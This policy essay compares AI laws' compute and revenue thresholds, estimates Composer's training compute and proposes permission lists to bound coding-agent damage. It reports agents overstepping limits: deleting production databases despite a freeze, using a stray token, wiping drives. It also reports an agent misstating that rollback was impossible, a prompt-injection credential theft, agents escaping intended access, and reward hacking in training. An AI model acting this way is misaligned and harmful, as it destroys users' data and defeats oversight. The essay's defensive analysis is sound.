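California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates, meaning companies under common control, had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

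Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through help with biological weapons or an unsupervised cyberattack.

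The revenue test matters only after a developer has met the compute test. The Indian Express put Cursor's annualized revenue at more than $2 billion in May 2026, over four times the limit. But a company of that size has no duties under SB 53 if all its models took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. The statute merely encourages developers to report serious incidents with smaller foundation models.

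New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same structure and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The governor signed a first version in December 2025, which identified covered developers by the cost of their compute. When she signed it, she and legislative leaders agreed to amend it by replacing this test with a $500 million revenue test (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). The legislature finished passing the amendment on 11 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

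Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the amended law's compute threshold as $10^{26}$ and notes that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. This exempts a bank that installs Composer. The exemption fits Cursor less well because Cursor changed the model's parameters, but Cursor would still have to exceed the compute threshold for the law to apply.

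| Law | Compute figure | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | More than $10^{23}$ (indicative) | Generates language, images or video; significant generality |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than $10^{25}$ (rebuttable) | General-purpose; the Commission can also designate a model below the figure |
| California SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ | Foundation model; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
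| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than $10^{26}$ | Foundation model; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |

A model needs to be checked separately against the definitions in Illinois's SB 315. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that states with similar-looking triggers may count compute differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

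California's legislature deliberately left out smaller developers. It wrote in its findings that it aimed to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", and accepted that models from such companies may one day pose catastrophic risks that require another law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. Its recommendations must keep the term "frontier model" at the frontier of development, so the review seems more likely to raise the compute threshold than to lower it far enough to cover a model like Composer.

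### An estimate for Composer

An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) gives two methods of estimating compute, one based on hardware and one on the model's architecture. For the hardware method, a developer multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. Cursor could do this from its own records. An outsider has to work from the architecture, using the $6ND$ rule (six operations per parameter for each training token).

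For Kimi K2.5, $N$ should be the 32 billion active parameters. Using the total of 1.04 trillion would make the result more than 30 times too large.

The token count is easy to get wrong. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, but this training began from a nearly finished version of an earlier model, Kimi K2, which Moonshot had trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. A cumulative count has to include both, so $D$ is about 30 trillion:

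$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (3 \times 10^{13}) \approx 5.8 \times 10^{24}$$

This agrees with Epoch AI's figure. It leaves out a final stage on longer documents and videos, which would add about 2 percent, as well as the image encoder and Moonshot's own reinforcement learning.

Dividing the base model's compute by its share of the total gives an estimate of the finished model's compute. This is $5.8 \times 10^{24} / 0.25$ for Composer 2 and $5.8 \times 10^{24} / 0.15$ for Composer 2.5. The lower estimates below count only 15 trillion tokens, in case Cursor left out the Kimi K2 stage when it calculated the shares.

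| Model | Base's share | Total, 15 trillion tokens | Total, 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | – | $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Composer 2 | 25% | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ |

All four Composer estimates fall between the European threshold of $10^{25}$ and the American threshold of $10^{26}$. Assuming the base model used $5.8 \times 10^{24}$, a finished model would fall below the European threshold only if the base accounted for more than about 58 percent of its total compute, and would exceed the American threshold only if the base accounted for less than about 6 percent.

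The same formula shows why small models are unlikely to reach $10^{25}$. A model with 3 billion active parameters, like Qwen3-Coder, would need about 556 trillion training tokens, roughly 18 times as many as Kimi K2.5. It would pass $10^{23}$ after fewer than 6 trillion. Nobody outside Cognition can do the calculation properly for SWE-1.6, because the company has not published the base model's name or its number of active parameters.

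Cursor's position could change with its next model. In May 2026 the company said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times more total compute. If that means ten times the compute of Composer 2.5, the new model would use roughly $2 \times 10^{26}$ to $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations, enough to exceed the compute threshold in California and New York.

### What could change the estimate

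Robinson did not define "compute". He may have meant operations, but companies also measure compute in chip-hours or money. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes training on Nvidia B300 chips in 8-bit and 4-bit number formats, which let chips perform more operations per hour than the 16-bit formats common in older training runs. If the shares refer to chip-hours and Moonshot used slower chips or formats, Cursor's share of the operations was larger than three quarters.

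Cursor's additional training of Composer 2.5 comes to about $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ operations in the higher estimate. If the true number were three times that, the model would just exceed the American threshold of $10^{26}$. A factor of three between chip generations and number formats is quite possible, and SB 53 has no discount for low-precision operations. Cursor's contribution would need to shrink almost eightfold for the model to fall below the European threshold of $10^{25}$. We can therefore be somewhat more confident that Composer 2.5 is above the European threshold than that it is below the American one.

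Another problem is that the 85 percent reported for Composer 2.5 might describe how Cursor divided its own budget. In that case, the other 15 percent wouldn't be the base, and the calculation would fail. The figure fits well with Robinson's earlier statement, though, because a model with the same base and more training should get a smaller share of its compute from the base.

Reinforcement learning makes compute harder to count because the model generates attempts before training on them, and regulators may or may not include that generation. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes about $2N$ operations and training on it takes about $6N$. If Cursor trained once on each token, leaving out generation would remove at most about a quarter of the compute for reinforcement learning. Composer 2's higher estimate would fall from $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ to no less than $1.9 \times 10^{25}$. The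 recital's mention of synthetic data suggests that generation should count in the EU. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning but does not specify which of its steps to count.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list other choices a regulator would have to make. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved version, so the regulator has to decide whether to count the repeated work. A developer may also try a new technique that brings no improvement, and the regulator has to decide whether to count the compute used on it. If a model keeps learning after release, its training compute has no obvious end point. This problem already exists with Composer, which Cursor updates from live use. A model close to a threshold could cross it through a series of small updates.

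### Whether a coding model is general-purpose

Cursor describes Composer 2 as a specialized model and attributes its low price to "specializing entirely on coding ability". A lawyer for a company like Cursor could argue that such a model lacks the significant generality that the AI Act requires of a general-purpose model. If the argument succeeded, the $10^{25}$ presumption would not apply, because only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk under the Act.

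The argument looks weak in Europe. Composer generates language, and its estimated compute is more than a hundred times the $10^{23}$ figure. Its base model, Kimi K2.5, is plainly general. It scored 87.6 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and can interpret images and video. Coding training may have weakened some of these abilities, but there is no reason to think it removed them. Cursor's own report also lists answering questions, writing plans and monitoring long-running jobs among Composer 2's common uses. Software work covers a wide range of tasks, from data analysis to debugging a payment system.

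The argument has a better chance under SB 53, where a foundation model must be "designed for generality of output" as well as trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Design depends partly on the maker's purpose, and Cursor's stated purpose is coding. A court could still look at what the model can do, or at the general-purpose design of its base model. The same model might therefore count as general-purpose in the EU but not as a foundation model in California, whatever its compute.

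### Designation by the Commission

A model below $10^{25}$ FLOP can still be subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties. The Commission can designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act. According to the summary in Recital 111, they include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can access.

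Several of these describe deployment. Composer 2.5 can use a terminal and a browser and keeps working in the background, and Grok Build lets one person manage dozens or hundreds of agents. A regulator who believes that risk increases with deployment autonomy could cite these facts to support a designation, and could make the same case for a much smaller model with similar tools and enough users.

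But autonomy and tool access are only evidence in an overall assessment. To be designated, a model must still match the most advanced models in capabilities or impact, and according to the recital, systemic risk results mainly from "particularly high capabilities". A weak agent with permission to delete one company's database is unlikely to qualify, however freely it acts, but one installed in tens of thousands of companies might, because the recital also covers models whose reach gives them a significant impact on the EU market.

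The Commission designates a model, but much of the autonomy and nearly all of the tool access it has to assess come from the harness and the customer's settings. The same model could look harmless in a chat window and worrying in Grok Build. The Commission's FAQ explains the designation procedure but names no model designated under it, so it gives no example of how the Commission would handle such a case. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment.

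### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these calculations by regulating large AI developers as companies. In their illustrative wording, a law would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They doubt that training compute will remain a good guide to risk, but much of their case is administrative. A company's spending changes more slowly than its models and is easier for legislators to understand.

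Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicines. Once a drug leaves the factory, nothing the manufacturer does makes it more dangerous, so regulators can approve each drug separately. But a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail. They think AI systems are more like the bank's product, because an attacker may find a new form of prompt injection or an employee may sabotage the developer's security. They point out that such attacks could do great harm even through models with no dangerous abilities of their own.

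Under their approach, a developer might have to disclose regularly whether any of its systems has gained major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies, and what tests it ran to find out. This would suit a product like Composer, which changes too often for anyone to say with confidence when an update becomes a new model.

The proposal could also bring a small developer's model under the law when a large developer buys the company. A company that spends $50 million a year on a coding model would be exempt. If a company that spends $3 billion on frontier models bought it, a law that treated the two as one group would immediately cover the coding model, even though its parameters, tools and customers hadn't changed. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't discuss acquisitions, but they want the law to cover closely related companies together where necessary. They suggest borrowing tests of common control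 from banking law to stop developers from splitting their spending among subsidiaries.

SB 53, by contrast, combines the revenue of affiliated companies but not the compute used to train their models. A small start-up that had trained a model with $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations could become a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if a rich company bought it. A sale doesn't change the status of a model trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor therefore leaves Composer 2.5 outside the law if the compute estimate is right, even if SpaceX's other models are well above the threshold. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, Composer 2.5 would probably come under the same regime as those models.

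Their definition, though, counts only spending on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a specialized developer that spent $1.5 billion on coding agents could again argue that its models aren't general and that none of the spending qualified. Spending is also a poor guide to the damage an agent can do inside a customer's systems. Two companies could sell equally capable agents with the same access to production databases, and only the one with the larger parent would have duties.

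Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law based on company size may miss dangerous models behind the frontier. They suggest that a separate company-based regime could work if the number of firms making such models were manageable, and they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate the remaining systems.

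## Listing what the agent is permitted to do

A permission list sets out what an agent can read, change or delete in one particular setting. It therefore reflects that a coding agent could do much more damage in a bank's live accounts than on a scratch copy of a website. Training compute and company revenue don't reflect this difference, because they are the same in both settings. The company that installs the agent can make the list itself, without knowing how the developer trained the model.

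### Why permissions limit the harm

Let $A$ be the set of actions that an agent can carry out, and let $L(a)$ be the loss from an action $a$. The worst single action then costs

$$L_{\max} = \max_{a \in A} L(a)$$

The formula does not include the model's ability. A better model may be less likely to take the worst action, but that action is still available to it. Removing an action from $A$ can lower the maximum but never raise it. An agent that can only read a database can't delete the records by mistake, however poor the model is.

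The formula covers only one action, so an agent that repeats a small mistake thousands of times can do more damage than the maximum. The formula also requires $A$ to be complete, which is difficult because permissions combine. An agent that can read files and run terminal commands can use any password it finds in those files. Everything the password gives access to then belongs in $A$, even if nobody meant the agent to have that access.

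### How to make the list

The list starts with the tools the harness provides, such as file search, editing, a terminal and a browser. It also includes every credential (password, key or access token) the agent can reach, even one that someone saved in a file years ago for another purpose. Whoever makes the list then checks what each credential opens, looks there for more credentials, and repeats this until nothing new turns up. One round may be enough in a small firm, but in a large company with shared administrator accounts, the search may cover most of the network.

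Each entry then needs four more facts:

- Can the agent only read, or can it also write, meaning change, delete, send or buy something? A terminal nearly always counts as write access, and so does a browser that can submit forms.
- Whose data does it reach? A programmer's own test files matter less than a colleague's work or a customer's records.
- Can anyone undo the effect, by what means and how quickly?
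- Does a person have to approve the action before it happens?

A limit should go on the list only if something outside the model enforces it. Telling the agent in its prompt never to delete anything may make deletion less likely, but the agent can still delete things.

The list also goes out of date. Someone may save a new password or switch off a confirmation setting, and Grok Build's bulk import of permission settings from a rival tool could change many entries at once. It makes sense to redo the list after every such change, not only when a new model comes out.

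### One coding agent in two settings

One example is an agent that runs on Composer 2.5 and has a terminal, file editing, web search and a browser. In the first setting, it works in a disposable container, an isolated environment that holds a copy of one codebase and has no network access. The harness outside the container still has to exchange text with the model, so if the model's developer hosts it, the code that the agent reads leaves the programmer's company.

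| Tool or credential | Access | Whose data it reaches | Can anyone undo the effect? | Does a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File search | Read | A copy of one codebase | Nothing to undo | No |
| File editing | Write | The same copy | Yes, with a new container | No |
| Terminal | Write | Everything in the container | Yes, with a new container | No |
| Web search and browser | None | – | – | – |
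| Finished code change | Write | The company's codebase | Yes, until it affects live data | Yes, before anyone merges it |

The finished code change is easy to forget. Work done in the container is useful only once it leaves, and a bad change that a reviewer accepts could damage customers' data weeks later.

In the second setting, the same agent runs on a programmer's Windows laptop, which also holds credentials for the production systems that customers use. The programmer has turned on automatic approval.

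| Tool or credential | Access | Whose data it reaches | Can anyone undo the effect? | Does a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File search | Read | Every file the programmer can open, including saved credentials | Not if the contents leave the laptop | No |
| File editing | Write | The project folder | Mostly, through version control | No |
| Terminal | Write | Every file the programmer can change | Often only from backups | No |
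| Web search and browser | Write | Any site the agent can log in to | Depends on the site | No |
| Database password | Write | Customers' records | Only from a backup kept elsewhere | No |
| Hosting token | Write | The servers behind the product | Depends on the hosting company | No |

File editing and the terminal need separate rows because a product may restrict one and not the other. In *Critical incident*, a thread on the Cursor user forum, Cursor's staff explain that the protection for files outside the project covers editing tools but not terminal commands. On Windows, the agent's terminal commands run with the user's permissions anywhere on the disk. The staff recommend a container, a virtual machine or Cursor's cloud agents for risky work.

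The benchmark scores and training compute are identical in the two settings. In the container, the agent can change things outside only through its finished code change, which a person approves. On the laptop, five entries let the agent change things without anyone's approval. The company could move the work into the container. If the agent has to stay on the laptop, the company could require approval for terminal commands, replace the database password with a read-only one, and take the hosting token off the machine.

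### Replit's agent and a shared database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app for the SaaStr community with Replit's agent, which creates software from descriptions in ordinary language. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. The Stack reported that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

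The agent could do this because Replit used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realized. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept making changes because nothing in Replit's system enforced the freeze.

Afterwards the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced automatic separation of development and production databases, and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. In its account, SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

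The Stack called the app a quickly made pet project and thought the word "production" overstated what it was. Lemkin also did not publish his full prompts, so outsiders cannot check how clear his instructions were. The cause of the deletion is still fairly certain, because Replit's main fix was to remove the agent's access to live data.

### Kiro and the AWS outage

The facts are more disputed in the case of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. The Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes that report and Amazon's reply.

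Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (access rights that someone had set up wrongly). It says the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) calls it a regional AWS outage, which sounds much larger than what Amazon describes.

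The two versions agree on permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that no second person had to approve the changes. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

Amazon also says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. That is probably true, and it is a reason to make a permission list. The excessive role was dangerous no matter who used it, and a list would have revealed the excess permissions before Kiro used them.

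Amazon's statements do not name the model. Kiro's *Claude Opus 4.5 support for AWS IAM Identity Center users* (2025) shows customers could choose among four Claude models that month, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's flagship. The engineers may have used any of them, or possibly a model customers could not select.

### PocketOS and a forgotten token

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and stresses that it was "Not Composer".

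The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the product, when a credential did not match. The agent found an access token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything. Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared from view too.

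The host confirms most of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the token had access to the whole account and that the deletion was immediate and irreversible. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface the agent used had no such delay. A permission list therefore has to record both what the agent may do and which interface it may use to do it.

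Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab writes that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, although Railway did not make this option obvious. They may both be partly right, because those limits restrict where a token works, while Crane wanted to restrict which operations it allows. Limiting the token to the staging environment would probably have prevented this deletion, but a token created to change domains in production might still have been able to delete the production volume.

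The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data and has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

Railway also offers agents a newer connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that with this connection "it’s not possible for an agent to go rogue" seems too strong. Railway already had safeguards in April, but the agent got around them by using an older interface and a token on the user's disk. The new connection helps only if nobody leaves such a token within the agent's reach.

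Crane published a text in which the agent lists the safety rules it had broken, which he treats as a confession. The text is a doubtful guide to why the agent acted as it did, because the model generated it afterwards, at Crane's request. But Crane says the rules it cites match Cursor's documented system prompt and his own project rules. If so, the agent's written instructions prohibited destructive actions, and they failed much as Lemkin's had.

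The agents at Replit and PocketOS ran on some of Anthropic's strongest models, and Kiro may have too. Their failures show that a strong model doesn't make up for excessive permissions, but they aren't evidence that small or specialized models are dangerous.

### Reports about Composer

Users have reported similar incidents with specialized models, but their reports are harder to verify. In *Bug Report* (2025), a user of Cursor's first Composer model complained that it had overwritten unsaved changes to their code without permission. Later reports on Cursor's forum describe much larger losses. *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command* concerns Composer 2, which a user ran with administrator rights on a Windows production server in May 2026. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, the user ran Composer 2.5 on a computer with no backups. The user in *128 Gigs of data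 deleted in a flash* had backups but still had to reinstall Windows. In *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, a fourth user lost files in nearly the same way with a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | What the user asked for | Loss the user reported | Approval of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | "sync" a code repository | About 250 GB, including live websites | Not stated |
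| Composer 2.5 | Copy a repository to the computer | Nearly everything on the main drive | Off |
| Composer 2.5 Fast | Fix and build a program | 128 GB, later put at 178 GB | Auto-review, but no request appeared |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Clear cached files | About 300 GB | Apparently off |

In all four, the agent tried to delete a folder by passing a command from one Windows command program to another. The two programs interpret quotation marks differently, which can reduce the folder's path to the root of the drive. The command then deletes everything on the drive, and one of its options suppresses the usual request for confirmation. Cursor's staff call this a known class of bugs and say that, on Windows, Cursor's agent lacks the kind of filesystem sandbox it has on macOS and Linux.

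The staff asked for logs and did not confirm the cause of the Composer 2 case in the thread, but they accepted the account of the Composer 2.5 case after seeing a screenshot of the commands. Nobody has published how many sessions each model ran, so these reports can't show whether Composer makes this mistake more often than Opus does. They do show that a specialized coding model can cause serious damage. Similar reports about Cognition's SWE models are hard to find, but those models may just have fewer users, or their users may complain elsewhere.

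OpenAI's models have a comparable problem on Macs. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records an investor's report that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent deleted most of the files in his home directory during a cleanup task. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), such deletions happen most often when users turn on full access and run the agent without a sandbox, and the model makes "an honest mistake" about which folder is temporary.

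Requiring approval would have stopped some of these deletions, but users have reasons to turn it off. One complained in the Opus thread that with Cursor's list of pre-approved commands, "Almost everything requires manual confirmation." A person can also approve a bad command. In the *Critical incident* thread, a user posted a long line of file-copying commands with a deletion at the end, and Cursor's staff agreed that it looked harmless. A listed action that needs a person's approval is therefore safer than one that doesn't, though perhaps not by much if that person sees hundreds of requests a day.

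### Whether anyone can undo a deletion

How much harm an agent does by deleting data depends on its environment, including whether the data can be recovered. One Cursor user said that Composer 2 had once deleted some files on a test server, but they were easy to restore from version control. The user who lost 300 GB to Opus 4.7 recovered about 250 GB with special software, but most of the files were corrupted. Others had to rely on their hosting company. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes how Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a course provider, and how AWS restored it.

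In a list of an agent's permissions, a backup counts as protection only if those permissions don't let the agent delete it. PocketOS had backups in the same volume that the agent deleted. Railway also kept copies at another site in case of disasters, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Practising a recovery beforehand would answer that question without anyone having to ask the agent, which in Replit's case gave the wrong answer.

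The age of the backup largely determines how much data a company permanently loses. Suppose a rental service takes 400 bookings a day. If it makes a backup every night and stores it elsewhere, a deletion destroys at most 400 bookings. If the same agent, using the same model, ran the same command when the backup was 90 days old, as PocketOS's roughly was, the company would lose about 36,000.

Backups don't help with everything. AWS restored the service that Kiro interrupted, but customers had gone without it for hours. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that agents also place orders and carry out transactions, which may be impossible to reverse, and that there may be no clearly defined safe state to return to. A password leak can be only partly undone, because the company can replace the password but can't take back whatever someone copied in the meantime.

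### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in the text that an agent's tools return make it work for an outsider instead of its user. The attack is possible because the model has no fully reliable way to tell information from orders in that text. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe a case in which an attacker planted instructions in a web page. An agent browsing for a user read the page, took the user's login credentials and sent them to an outside server.

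That theft required the agent to read text written by a stranger, have access to something worth stealing, and be able to send data out. A permission list shows all three conditions, and the laptop meets them all. In the container without network access, a comment in a downloaded code library could still contain hidden instructions, but the agent has no production credentials to steal and no browser to send them with. The agent could still put a flaw into the finished code change, so the reviewer remains important.

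Heim and Koessler point out that more capable models tend to be harder to manipulate. If that holds for prompt injection, a cheaper specialized model would be easier to hijack than a frontier one. This is a broad tendency, though, and a developer can train a small model to resist hidden instructions or neglect to do so with a large one. Coding benchmarks such as CursorBench measure whether an agent finishes its task, not whether it resists prompt injection. A company choosing a specialized agent should therefore ask the agent's developer for injection tests on the same model and harness that it plans to use.

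Better resistance may also help less than it seems to. Suppose a weak model follows 5% of hidden instructions and a strong one follows 1%. An attacker who gets 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.99 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

The percentages are invented, and real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists a trick once will often resist it again. But an attacker who can keep trying has decent odds even against the better model. It is safer to assume that an outsider will eventually control the agent, and to grant it only permissions that would be tolerable for an outsider to have.

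### Agents that do not stay within their permissions

All of this assumes that an agent can do only what its permissions allow. The main objection is that a sufficiently capable agent may find a way past them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which their agents reached external systems they were not supposed to enter. For a model that can take over a simulated company network, as Mythos Preview did in AISI's tests, a badly secured barrier may be just another technical problem to solve to finish the task.

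Ability still affects the formula through $A$. A weak agent's set of possible actions contains roughly what people have given it, knowingly or not. A strong agent's set also contains whatever it can obtain by exploiting flaws, including flaws that people haven't found and so can't list.

Some breaches require less skill. The agent at PocketOS did something Crane had never authorized, but it only had to read a file and use the token inside, which a much weaker model could have done. A careful list would have included that token, so this case mostly shows why the list should be made properly. The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic present a harder problem, because even a complete list of tools and credentials can be wrong about what an agent can reach.

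A permission list gives a fairly reliable upper limit on the damage a weak model can do by accident, as long as the list includes stray credentials and something outside the model enforces every restriction. The limit is less reliable against attackers, because someone who hijacks a weak agent can supply the skill it lacks, for example by hiding a ready-made exploit in the text the agent reads.

The list is still worth making for a strong model, because the largest accidents described here involved ordinary access that nobody had thought to remove. But the agent may be able to reach more than the list includes, so the company also has to test the barriers, keep production credentials off any machine the agent uses, and store the activity logs where the agent can't change them.

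Composer 2.5 is probably closer to the strong group for this purpose, given its coding scores and the reward hacking Cursor caught during its training. A company that runs it in a container should therefore try to reach the internet from inside that container before writing "None" in the row for network access.

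## Estimating the effect of speed and scale of use

A permission list covers what one agent can do in one setting. Two agents with the same list can still differ in how fast they act and how many copies are running. Both affect how much damage happens before a person can intervene.

### How many actions a person can approve

Cognition's SWE models generate up to 950 tokens per second, so they can write a 100-token command in about 0.1 seconds. According to Cognition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs at a thirteenth of that speed, so it would take about 1.4 seconds. A programmer who needs 10 seconds to read and judge a command can check six a minute.

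An agent acts more slowly than its token speed suggests, because it also has to wait for its tools. When SWE-1.5 reached 950 tokens per second, Teo and colleagues found that delays they could once ignore had become the main bottleneck. They rewrote the parts of Windsurf that check code and run commands, which saved up to two seconds per step. Many models also take time to generate reasoning before a command. The table uses invented values for the tool delay (two seconds per action) and, in the last row, for the reasoning (1,000 tokens).

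| What each action includes | At 950 tokens per second | At 73 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 0.1 s (570 a minute) | 1.4 s (44 a minute) |
| Command and tool delay | 2.1 s (28.5 a minute) | 3.4 s (17.8 a minute) |
| Command, tool delay and reasoning | 3.2 s (19 a minute) | 17.1 s (3.5 a minute) |

Once the tool delay is included, a model that generates text 13 times faster acts only 1.6 times faster, and the reviewer can't keep up with either model. Serving speed makes the difference only in the last row, where the reviewer could follow the slower model but not the faster one. In general, one person can keep up with $n$ agents if

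$$c \ge n r$$

where $c$ is the time an agent takes per action and $r$ is the time a review takes. If every action takes a minute, perhaps because the agent keeps running long tests, one person can check six agents.

A harness that requires approval makes the agent wait, so no command runs unreviewed, but each action takes 10 seconds longer. With the two-second tool delay and no reasoning, the fast model then completes 5.0 actions a minute and the slow one 4.5, so the customer gets about 10% more work from a model that is 13 times faster. A task with 33 steps, the average for Composer 2.5 on Cursor's benchmark, would take the fast model just over a minute without approval and nearly seven minutes with it. Anyone who chose the product for its speed therefore has a reason to turn approval off, or to click "accept" without reading.

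Longer tasks make this worse. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions tasks in which the agent makes hundreds of tool calls, and 300 of them would take 50 minutes to review at ten seconds each. Both Cursor and Cognition also penalized long attempts during training, which encouraged their models to make several tool calls in parallel, so a reviewer may have to judge several actions at once. Short tasks can also be too fast to review. One of Cognition's engineers reported that SWE-1.5 finishes one kind of configuration change in under five seconds, where earlier agents took about 20, so the task would be over before a reviewer had finished checking one step.

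Approval can still work if the harness requires it only for actions that could do lasting damage. If that applies to one action in 20, the fast model produces about 1.4 requests a minute, and one person can handle four such agents. But Grok Build lets a user manage dozens to hundreds of agents. With 100 of them, a reviewer could keep up only if no more than about one action in 475 needed approval. A company running agents on that scale has to rely mostly on automatic limits and on people who check the finished work.

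### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock markets faced this problem before coding agents existed. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the fault in detail in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

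Knight had stopped using one function of this program in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter was supposed to stop the code from sending more orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. In July 2012 a technician installing new code missed one of the program's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, the seven updated servers processed them correctly, but the eighth ran the old code, which could no longer tell when an order was complete.

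In 45 minutes, Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 per second. The trades left Knight with several billion dollars in unintended stock positions. Knight's losses averaged about $10 million per minute.

People had chances to stop the faulty trading. An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. Knight's monitoring tool did not display the limits or generate alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. While the program kept trading, technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly,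 which activated the old function on those as well.

The program was simple, and its fault was a missing counter. The SEC wrote that speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". If the program had sent one order a minute, the same fault would have produced at most 45 unwanted orders per customer order in those 45 minutes, and someone would probably have noticed.

### Limits attached to market access

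When Knight failed, the US already required brokers to block orders that look erroneous or exceed preset financial limits before those orders reach an exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced this requirement as part of Rule 15c3-5. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, and it may not rely only on a customer's assurances. It must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

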